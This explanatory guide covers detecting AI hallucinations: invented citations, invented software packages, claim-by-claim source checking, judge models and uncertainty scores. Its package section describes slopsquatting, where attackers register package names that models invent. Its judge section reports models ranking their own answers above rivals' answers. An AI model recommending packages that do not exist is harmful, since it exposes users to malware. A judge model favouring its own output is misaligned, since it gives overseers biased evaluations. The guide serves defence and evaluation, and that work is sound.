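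*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint sites, where researchers post work before journals review it, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that didn't look like academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again more carefully reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found a clear record or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

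Some real references fail all these lookups, and the researchers did not try to identify them one by one. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they treated that earlier level as the normal rate of false alarms. Only the rise above it counts as invention. By August 2025 the estimated rates were:

| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references |
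|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 if the trend to August continued. About 1.7 million references (1.54% of 111 million) were still unmatched before the Google Scholar search, far more than that estimate, so most of them were probably real.

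Invented references are spread across many papers, with few in each. The share of arXiv papers with a small fraction of their references unmatched (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A team therefore can't check three references in a document and assume the rest are real. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists.

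These rates are probably too low, because the method compares only titles and would normally accept the Jackson reference. The link to language models is indirect but plausible, since papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references. The data end in August 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest models, which reportedly almost never cite works that don't exist.

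Lookups may also become less reliable. Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries that other papers cite but that researchers could not link to any real publication. A citation check should therefore find the publisher's record or the paper itself, since a Google Scholar entry may exist only because someone cited it.

### The KPMG report

On 12 June 2026, GPTZero published an analysis of a report on AI agents that the consulting firm KPMG had released in October 2025. Only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 resembled a real source but had paraphrased titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. Four organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, said the report described their use of AI incorrectly (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG withdrew the report and said in a statement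 that it was reviewing how the report came to be published (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*).

GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool wrote the citations, because a person would be unlikely to paraphrase titles so consistently. However, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the tool and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. GPTZero also has a product to sell, and it acknowledges that its checker raises false alarms because the checker flags any citation it can't verify online.

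GPTZero's table of individual citations shows why a team should record whether a cited source exists separately from whether it supports the claim. Of the five citations GPTZero accepted as real, one fully supported KPMG's claim, two partly supported it and two did not. Of the 16 GPTZero classed as hallucinated, six still led to a source that supported the claim. The next section covers checks for support.

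Simple rules would have flagged some of the report's claims for checking. One citation for a railway's use of AI agents appears to refer to a 2019 press release, years before such products were on sale. The report also gave 55% as the share of chief executives who ranked AI as their top investment priority, while KPMG's own survey from the same month gave 71% for a similar statement. GPTZero allows that this difference may have an innocent explanation, so a rule should send it to an editor instead of correcting it automatically. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described similar problems in several PwC reports.

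### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. A package is a bundle of code that someone has published for other programmers to use in their software. Python programmers usually get packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming tasks based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They took package names from install commands in the output and also asked each model which packages the code and the task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages.

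Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The invented name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. Repeating a question and comparing the answers would therefore miss many of these errors.

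Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates of invented package mentions ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, with the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names from install and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of the five, although it had the highest rate of invented references among Naser's ten models.

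False alarms have distorted this research too. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting modules such as `json` as invented had raised measured hallucination rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. These modules come with Python, so they don't appear in the registry. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted correct lines such as `import PIL` as hallucinations because the package that provides `PIL` is called Pillow. Removing such cases and other errors lowered Churilov's rates by about a fifth.

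Churilov's final procedure is a good model for a product. Churilov checked each name against the live registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and classified a name as absent only if all the results agreed. Timeouts and server errors counted as unknown.

### How an invented name becomes a security risk

Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent and publish a malicious package under one of them. A programmer who later installs that package at a model's suggestion may run the attacker's code. This attack has been called "slopsquatting" since April 2025 (*slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, 2025). Names that recur are the most useful to an attacker, and Churilov found 104 that all five models tested had invented.

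Of the 2,282 invented package names that Churilov tracked, only 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. But attackers can work on a much larger scale. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (in French), describes a campaign that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, under plausible names of the kind that models invent. The packages infected a computer when a program imported them, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped them.

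An existence lookup can't stop an attacker who registers a package name that models hallucinate, because the name then exists. It also passes harmless packages that do the wrong job. A model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may suggest `tabula`, which exists on PyPI. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found that it formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of their package recommendations as hallucinated, and about half of the names existed on PyPI.

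### Allowing only known packages

The better defence is to restrict installation to packages the team has already approved. The team lists their exact names and versions and sets up a private registry that supplies only those. If a model suggests any other package, the installation fails and a person reviews the request. In the PDF example, if the list included `tabula-py` but not `tabula`, the attempt to install `tabula` would fail immediately.

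The reviewer should follow the link from the project's own website to the registry, because searching for the name the model gave may lead to an impostor package. The registration date is another clue. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it. This rule wrongly flags genuine new packages that a model found by searching the web.

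Approving exact versions matters because an attacker may take over a package that was safe when the team reviewed it. The list does slow programmers down when they need a package that isn't on it. It is still needed even if the model is given package information before it answers. When Djire and colleagues gave small open models this information, the rate of invented names fell in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. The list matters most for agents that install packages themselves, because the code may run before anyone reads the package's name.

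## Checking claims against source documents and the web

A lookup can establish that a cited paper or court case exists, but a person or a model has to read the source to judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Automated support checks use a model to compare the answer with the documents the product fetched or, if there are none, with pages from a web search. Most check the answer one claim at a time.

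### The procedure on a four-claim answer

The usual steps are:

1. *Split the answer into claims*, leaving out opinions, greetings and anything else that evidence can't settle.
2. *Make each claim understandable alone* by replacing words such as "he" and "it" with names.
3. *Find evidence*, meaning the passages that bear on the claim.
4. *Decide* whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
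5. *Combine the verdicts* into a decision about the whole answer.

Suppose a clinic's software gives a model this note: "Mr Lee developed a rash on 2 May. On 4 May he started amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day, for a chest infection. The rash had gone by 9 May." The model writes this summary: "Mr Lee started amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, on 4 May. The dose was 250 mg three times a day. He developed a rash after starting it."

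| Claim | Evidence in the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Lee started amoxicillin on 4 May | "On 4 May he started amoxicillin" | Supported |
| Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin | None | Not addressed |
| Mr Lee's dose was 250 mg three times a day | "500 mg three times a day" | Contradicted |
| Mr Lee developed a rash after starting amoxicillin | Rash on 2 May, amoxicillin on 4 May | Contradicted |

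The claim about penicillin is true, but nothing in the note supports it. The claim about the rash combines two facts from the note in the wrong order. This mistake may be the most harmful, because a doctor who reads the claim later could conclude that Mr Lee is allergic to penicillin.

### Splitting an answer without losing its meaning

Models rarely distort an answer when they split it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check in which two of its authors compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated the answer, and another 13 made no sense on their own. Fan and colleagues checked the extractor they built for HalluHard against two human annotators. In ten replies, it extracted 128 claims, only one of which should have been left out. It missed none of the claims the annotators found,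 and it found seven that one or both of them had missed.

Nobody can check a claim like "He developed a rash after starting it" on its own, without knowing who "he" is and what "it" was. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists such ambiguous references among the weaknesses of FActScore, which compares each claim separately with Wikipedia pages. Similarly, a function call taken out of a reply may look invented because the reply defines the function a few lines earlier, so HalluHard's judge reads coding replies whole.

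Splitting too finely is a worse mistake because it can hide an error completely. If the software splits the last claim about Mr Lee into "Mr Lee developed a rash" and "Mr Lee started amoxicillin", the note supports both, and the check misses the false order of events. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model first identify the relationships within a sentence, then preserve them when it writes the claims. Words such as "after", "because" and "instead of" should stay attached to the facts they connect.

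Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly checkers handle errors of this kind. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, split each into events, shuffled the events and had GPT-4o-mini write a new account in that order. In one original summary, a man's violence comes before a breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. The altered version makes the outing seem to have provoked the violence, although each event did happen.

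FActScore's method had an AUROC of 50% on these accounts, the same as chance. GPT-4o-mini reached 64% when it judged each account as a whole. Zheng and colleagues' checker, DoveScore, verifies the order of events as well as each fact, and it beat the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. These errors were planted and deliberately hard, and a current model would probably score higher when reading the whole text. But a better model won't help a claim-by-claim check if splitting the text into claims has already removed the error.

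Models also make this kind of mistake without being prompted to deceive. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that open models combined true facts about different people or things with the same name into a single false paragraph. For four widely used models, a score that accounted for this error was more than 10% lower than the FActScore. A team can guard against both problems by adding a single check that the whole answer matches the source on the order of events, causes and identities.

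### Giving each claim its own evidence

Splitting a complex claim into smaller ones helps only if each smaller claim is matched with the right evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex claims from Twitter posts about breaking news into 1,169 smaller ones. Annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each smaller claim. A language model then judged whether the original claims were true.

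Splitting claims improved the model's results when each small claim came with its own evidence sentences. When the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every small claim, splitting did not help and often made the results worse, on this dataset and two others. The best results are an upper limit, because the model was given the correct verdict on each small claim, which a real product would not have.

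A product that pastes the same 50-page file next to each of 12 claims may therefore do worse than one that checks the whole answer once. The product should instead search the file separately for each claim and give the checker only the few passages that match. For the last claim about Mr Lee, the search has to return both dated sentences, because the one about amoxicillin doesn't show on its own that the rash came first.

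### Combining the verdicts

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to compute the share of claims that the source supports. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives this as a formula, along with one for how much the answer covers:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

factual recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

K is the number of supported claims a full answer should contain. Recall matters because an answer with just one supported claim and no others has a precision of 100%. If a full summary of Mr Lee's note needs four supported claims, that answer has a recall of only 25%.

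The summary of Mr Lee's note has a precision of 25%, because the note supports one of its four claims. Splitting the last claim in two would raise this to 60%, or three claims in five, without changing a word of the summary. Precision also counts a wrong dose and a missing source for a fact about penicillin as equally bad. It is useful for comparing versions of a product, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to show an answer.

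A team can set separate rules for claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't address. For example, a clinic might hold back any summary with a claim that contradicts the source note, and either delete claims that the note doesn't address or check them against a drug reference. A general assistant might leave unaddressed claims in its answers.

If a single failed claim blocks the whole answer, longer answers are more likely to be blocked by mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, and these mistakes are independent, a correct answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.95²⁰). Long answers therefore need either a checker that very rarely rejects correct claims or a second check of each rejected claim before the product blocks the answer.

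### Entailment classifiers and token-level detectors

An entailment classifier is a small model trained to take a passage and a claim and give the probabilities that the passage supports the claim (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). It runs quickly on an ordinary processor, but it uses only the passage and claim it receives, so its results depend on the earlier steps that supply them.

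A token-level detector doesn't split the answer first. It takes the source, question and answer together as input and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, so it can identify the exact words the source doesn't support.

HaluGate uses both. Its developers at vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describe it in vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*. In their example, a lookup returns that builders put up the Eiffel Tower in 1887–1889 and that it is 330 metres tall, but the model answers 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate handles such a case in three stages:

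1. A classifier decides whether the user's prompt asks for facts. The developers estimate that about 35% of prompts, such as requests for poems, don't.
2. A token-level detector compares the answer with the lookup result and flags "1950" and "500 meters".
3. An entailment classifier compares each flagged phrase with the source. It marks contradictions as errors and neutral phrases as unverifiable, and it drops the flag if the source supports the phrase after all.

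vLLM's developers report an F1 of only 59% for the token-level detector. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The entailment stage can remove false alarms, but it can't recover missed errors because it checks only flagged phrases. The developers give no accuracy figure for the stages together. They also tried training a single model to classify the type of error in each token, but its F1 was 21.7%.

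HaluGate's main advantage is speed. It adds 76 milliseconds to a typical request and 162 to a slow one, compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that a model may take to write the answer. Detection takes longer for longer sources, about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000. HaluGate can't check a factual answer that comes without a document or lookup result, so it labels such answers as unverified. It also skips prompts about code, for which a product needs lookups and tests to catch invented functions and packages.

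Xu and colleagues went further with their HAD models, which detect an error, locate it and write a correction in one pass. They report that the models outperform earlier detectors on several test sets. However, one of those sets, HaluEval, contains planted errors that are easy to spot, and they trained the models on about 90,000 synthetic examples. A team should therefore test the models on natural errors before relying on them.

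### Judge models

A judge model is a general language model with instructions for grading. It can compare dates, follow an argument across several paragraphs and explain its verdict, so it handles a claim like the one about Mr Lee's rash better than a small classifier does. But it is slower, more expensive and sensitive to how its instructions are worded.

*Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes how the monitoring software company Datadog uses a language model as a judge to check answers against their sources. The judge lists every disagreement between the answer and the source, quotes the relevant words from both, and labels each disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It can withdraw a disagreement if the quotations turn out to agree. Ordinary code then uses the completed list to decide whether the answer passes. The judge first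 reasons in free text, and a smaller model puts the result into a fixed format, because a strict format can make a model reason less well.

Datadog tested this method on HaluBench, which contains errors that a model planted on request, and on RAGTruth, which has natural errors labelled by people. The comparison includes Lynx, an open judge with 8 billion parameters from Patronus AI, and GPT-4o with Patronus AI's instructions. These are the vendor's figures, in per cent:

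| Judge | HaluBench F1 | RAGTruth precision | RAGTruth recall | RAGTruth F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Datadog's method | 84.4 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o, Patronus AI's instructions | 86.2 | 90.5 | 68.1 | 77.7 |
| Lynx | 83.6 | 63.7 | 86.1 | 73.3 |

Datadog emphasises that its method has the highest F1 on RAGTruth, but Patronus AI's instructions did better on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, GPT-4o found 83% of the bad answers with Datadog's instructions and 68% with Patronus AI's, which produced fewer false alarms. A team should therefore test the exact instructions it plans to use. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current judges would probably score higher.

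Published speeds and prices for judges are rough. vLLM, which is promoting an alternative to judges, estimates that a GPT-4 judge takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs $0.01 to $0.03 per request, and that a judge run on a team's own hardware takes 0.5 to 2 seconds. At the GPT-4 prices, checking 100,000 answers a month would cost $1,000 to $3,000, though GPT-4 is an old model. The published accuracy figures don't allow a fair comparison with HaluGate, because HaluGate's F1 is calculated over tokens and Datadog's over whole answers.

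### Claims that come without a source

When an answer has no source, the checker has to find one. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), introduced in 2024 with the LongFact benchmark, became the standard tool for this. SAFE extracts self-contained claims from the answer. For each claim, a model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

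This works well for facts that encyclopedias cover. But SAFE uses only snippets, the few lines of text a search engine shows under each link. Fan and colleagues point out that it may reject a true claim because the supporting passage is in a table or footnote further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. SAFE can also be expensive. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* notes that long answers usually contain hundreds of claims, and checking 100 claims with five searches each takes 500 searches.

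HalluHard's judge, which Fan and colleagues built for answers with citations, reads the documents themselves:

1. An extractor picks out claims that have both a citation and something attributed to it. It skips works that the answer merely lists.
2. A planning model searches for the source and looks at five results per round. It stops when it has enough evidence, or after five rounds.
3. In each round, the software typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF.
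4. It divides the text into blocks and keeps those most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
5. The judge model gives one verdict on whether the reference is right and another on whether its content supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can browse the web takes over.

Under the instructions for legal claims, a claim fails if the source only partly supports it or if the citation gives the wrong year or page number. An admission of uncertainty never counts as a hallucination.

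Under the instructions, a claim also doesn't count as a hallucination if the judge can't open the source. This rule is fair to the models in a benchmark, but a product should record such a claim as unchecked.

### How well these judges agree with people

To test their judge, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check the claims in ten responses to research questions. The work took about ten hours, because the students had to understand the cited papers first. These are the rates of agreement:

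| Comparison | Is the reference right? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One human with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three automatic methods are about as good as people at checking references. They do worse on content, where HalluHard's judge, which reads full documents, comes closest to people. In about half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text. In one case, a response cited a review of a type of hypothetical particle to support a statement about rare decays. SAFE rejected the statement because the snippets described the review only in general terms, while HalluHard's judge found the relevant discussion in the full paper.

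The sample is small, with just over 120 claims. The 95% Wilson interval is roughly 81% to 93% for HalluHard's judge on content and 74% to 88% for SAFE, and the two differ by about seven claims. Claims from the same response also tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show. The figures are raw agreement, not corrected for chance as kappa is. For the machines, they measure agreement with the labels the two humans settled on, and for the humans, they measure agreement with each other.

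A second check covered 100 legal claims. A human annotator reviewed the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. These rates are close to those from the first set, although seeing the verdicts may have swayed the annotator.

Although the judge read full documents, it took about as long as OpenAI's model with web search and cost about a third as much. The searches for ten responses cost $0.11, and the rest of the cost was for GPT-5-mini, which did the judging. For 100,000 similar responses, the searches alone would cost about $1,100.

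### When a judge can't find the evidence

A judge that finds no evidence for a claim may conclude that the claim is false. Fan and colleagues found that this was the most common reason for wrong verdicts on legal references. In one case, the judge rejected a citation to a 2003 federal appeals court decision, *Chapa v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*. It had found the opinion online but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers, which were correct.

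The remedy is to let the judge abstain when the evidence doesn't settle a claim. Akhter and colleagues' annotators labelled a small claim true if the evidence supported it, false if the evidence contradicted it, and unverified if the evidence was insufficient or ambiguous. The researchers also found that a model's labelling mistakes harmed the final verdict on the whole claim significantly less when the model had abstained than when it had confidently chosen the wrong answer.

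The product should also record why a claim is unverified. If the page is behind a login, another copy of the source is needed. If the judge has read the whole document and it never mentions the subject, that is a reason to remove the claim. If the judge saw only selected passages, a second search with different words may find the one that was missed.

### When the source is wrong

Checking a claim against a source is reliable only if the source is right. If the nurse who wrote Mr Lee's note dated the rash 2 May instead of 6 May, the checker will reject a correct statement that the rash came after the drug. It will also pass an answer that repeats an outdated tax rate from the source. Biswas and Vernier treat checking the source as a separate problem, which their method does not try to solve.

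Datadog's instructions may strengthen the assumption. They call the source "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer", so that the judge treats the source as the authority. This is sensible when the source is a company's current handbook, but risky when the source is whatever a web search returned.

A team can reduce the risk by restricting searches to sources it trusts. HalluHard instructs its judge to prefer official court websites and collections of laws when checking legal claims. For facts that change, the product should also store each source's date and reject sources that are too old. A second source is useful only if it is independent, since ten news sites that copied the same press release will all repeat its mistakes.

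The agreement figures for SAFE and HalluHard's judge don't measure this risk. For example, HalluHard's content verdict records whether a cited paper supports a claim, so a claim can pass even if the paper is wrong.

### Strictness, wording and length

Most of the remaining content mistakes by HalluHard's judge came from reading claims too strictly or too loosely. One response credited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck with the idea that teachers should guide struggling students with questions, and added sample questions about physics. The judge rejected the claim because the questions weren't in the book. OpenAI's model and the human annotators accepted it as a fair paraphrase.

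In a trademark case, HalluHard's judge made the opposite mistake and accepted a general rule about puns in brand names, although the court had discussed only the spelling of "Fish-Fri". The two human annotators disagreed mainly about how closely a claim had to follow its source, so part of the problem is an unclear standard. The judge's instructions should therefore include the written rules for human labellers, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable paraphrases.

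To find out how much wording affects the judge's verdicts, a team can rewrite 100 claims without changing their meaning and run the judge on both versions. When the two verdicts on a claim differ, at least one is wrong. The team can also ask the judge to quote the passage it relied on, then use software to search the source for those exact words. If the quotation isn't there, the product should discard the verdict.

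When judges compare or score whole answers, they also favour some because of their position in a list, their length or their tone, according to evidence cited in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that when an answer to a medical question was twice as long, judges placed it 1.3 places higher on average in a ranking of eight. Some of that may be deserved, since longer answers can contain more useful detail. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which long answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

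Shuffling the order of the answers is an easy way to correct for position bias. Length bias is harder to correct for, but having the judge check one claim at a time reduces the chance that a long answer scores higher because of its length.

### Preference for a model's own output

A judge may also favour answers that it wrote itself. This is difficult to measure, because a strong model may rank its own answers first for the good reason that they are the best. Ansari and colleagues solved the problem by comparing different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The measure of bias was:

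bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average:

| Judge | Bias in places | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% |
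| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column shows why a simple count of wins is misleading. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually ranked it first too. The Qwen models ranked their own answers low, but still higher than the other judges did. Scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher.

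Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias; in a test on 200 questions, showing them reduced it by 0.09 places. The models may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which remains when the names are hidden. Removing the detailed grading criteria also made little difference, leaving the bias at 1.26 places. The bias was smaller, at 0.5 to 0.6 places, in simulated conversations between doctors and patients.

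Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows yet how often a judge was right to prefer its own. Ranking answers depends more on taste than deciding whether a passage supports a claim, so the bias may be weaker in claim checking. It probably doesn't disappear there, since Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which self-preference persisted even when judges answered yes-or-no questions.

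Judges may also prefer AI-written answers to human ones. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that found this in judges of clinical answers. The preference seemed to depend more on an answer's length and language than on whether the judge could tell who had written it. A product that uses a model to choose between its own draft and an expert's shorter correction may therefore keep the draft.

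Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families and reporting each judge's results separately. They did not test how well such a panel agrees with doctors, but their figures show how it dilutes a judge's bias towards its own answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol is one of eight judges with equal votes, its bias of 2.94 places moves the average rank of its own answer by only 0.37. Excluding each model from grading its own answers removes even this. It may be wise to exclude other models from the same family too, because judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each model's rankings of its own answers, so it doesn't prove that one GPT model favours another.

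A product usually needs only one judge, and the simplest precaution is to choose one from a different company than the model that writes the answers. The team can test the judge on answers that people have labelled, using errors from both companies' models. If it passes 30% of the errors from its own company's models and 15% of those from the other's, it is too lenient towards its own. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so the judge may still accept a popular misconception.

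## Reading the model's own uncertainty

When an answer has no source to check against and a web search doesn't settle it, a team can still look for signs that the model was guessing, such as low token probabilities or different answers to the same question. These signals reflect only the model's uncertainty, so they can mark an answer as risky but can't confirm that it is true. Most of them fail when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

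### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave each token as it wrote. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the usual score is the average of their logarithms:

score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Raising e to the power of this score turns it back into a typical probability per token. Without the division by N, long answers would score worse than short ones just because they contain more tokens. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note that dividing by length has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

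Averaging the token probabilities in an answer can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose 39 tokens of a 40-token answer each have a probability of 95%, and the last token of a year has a probability of 10%. The geometric mean is still about 90%. The lowest probability in the answer would expose the doubtful year, but it would also flag a harmless, unusual choice of word. Neither score helps detect a false statement that the model has learned well, because every token in it may have a high probability.

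### Asking the model

A team can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage and treat 100 minus that figure as the risk. This works through any interface and adds only a few tokens. However, the figure is itself generated text and need not match the probabilities the network computed. If the model writes "95%" after nearly every answer, the figure can't separate good answers from bad ones. Asking the model to reason first improved stated confidence in some settings but not in others, according to earlier work cited in *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

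A different approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. The standard version, called P(True), has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Show the model all of them, followed by the most probable one.
3. Ask whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false.
4. Use the probability of "a" as the confidence score.

Farquhar and colleagues also put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, which improves the score but requires questions with known answers. If the interface doesn't return token probabilities, a team gets only a verdict of true or false, but it can repeat the request ten times and use the share of "true" verdicts as the score.

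When a model judges whether its own answer is true, that verdict can also be a hallucination. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, asked open models to judge their own answers, and one model's verdicts were right only 65% of the time on average across four sets of questions. To detect hallucinations more reliably, they train one detector on signals from the answer and another on signals from the verdict, and penalise the pair when their predictions are logically inconsistent. If the model calls its answer true, the answer and the verdict must be both right or both wrong, and if it calls the answer false, exactly one of them must be right. After training, only the answer detector is used, so the model doesn't need to be asked for a verdict.

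### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares an answer with several new answers to the same prompt. For each sentence, an entailment classifier estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts it. The average is the sentence's risk:

risk = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Suppose an answer gives 1924 as the year a museum opened. Two of four new answers also give 1924, a third gives 1931 and the fourth gives no date. If the classifier assigns them contradiction probabilities of 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 and 0.12, the risk is their average, 0.28. Because the method scores each sentence separately, it can flag one doubtful date in a long biography.

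A cheaper variant counts words. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) pools the answer with the new samples and estimates the probability of each word t as:

p(t) = (count of t + 1) / (total words + distinct words)

The risk of a word is −ln p(t). In a pool of 200 words, 80 of them distinct, a year that appears six times has a risk of 3.7, and a year that appears only in the original answer has a risk of 4.9. *SelfCheck-Eval* also adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings, so that rewording isn't mistaken for a change of fact. A team that copies this step should check that its software doesn't treat 1924 and 1931 as near-synonyms.

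SelfCheckGPT's accuracy varies a lot. *CausalGaze*, by Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that SelfCheckGPT's AUROC ranged from 53% to 73% across three small open models and four datasets.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a set of answers is spread. It is misleading when computed over exact wordings, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as three different answers. In a *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues solve this by grouping answers by meaning first. Their method is designed to detect confabulations, or arbitrary wrong answers. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

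The method has three steps:

1. *Sample ten answers* at a temperature of 1. Temperature is the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.
2. *Group them by meaning.* Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group.
3. *Compute the entropy of the groups*, where P(C) is the probability of group C:

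semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

In the full version, P(C) comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. In the discrete version, it is simply the group's share of the samples, so the team needs nothing but text. Suppose ten answers about the museum fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1:

| Opening year | Answers | P(C) | −P(C) ln P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1926 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
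| 1931 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit when entropy is calculated with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. The score applies to the question, so it is 0.90 whether the product shows the user 1924 or 1931. To score the answer itself, a team can use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 60% for 1924 and 10% for 1931.

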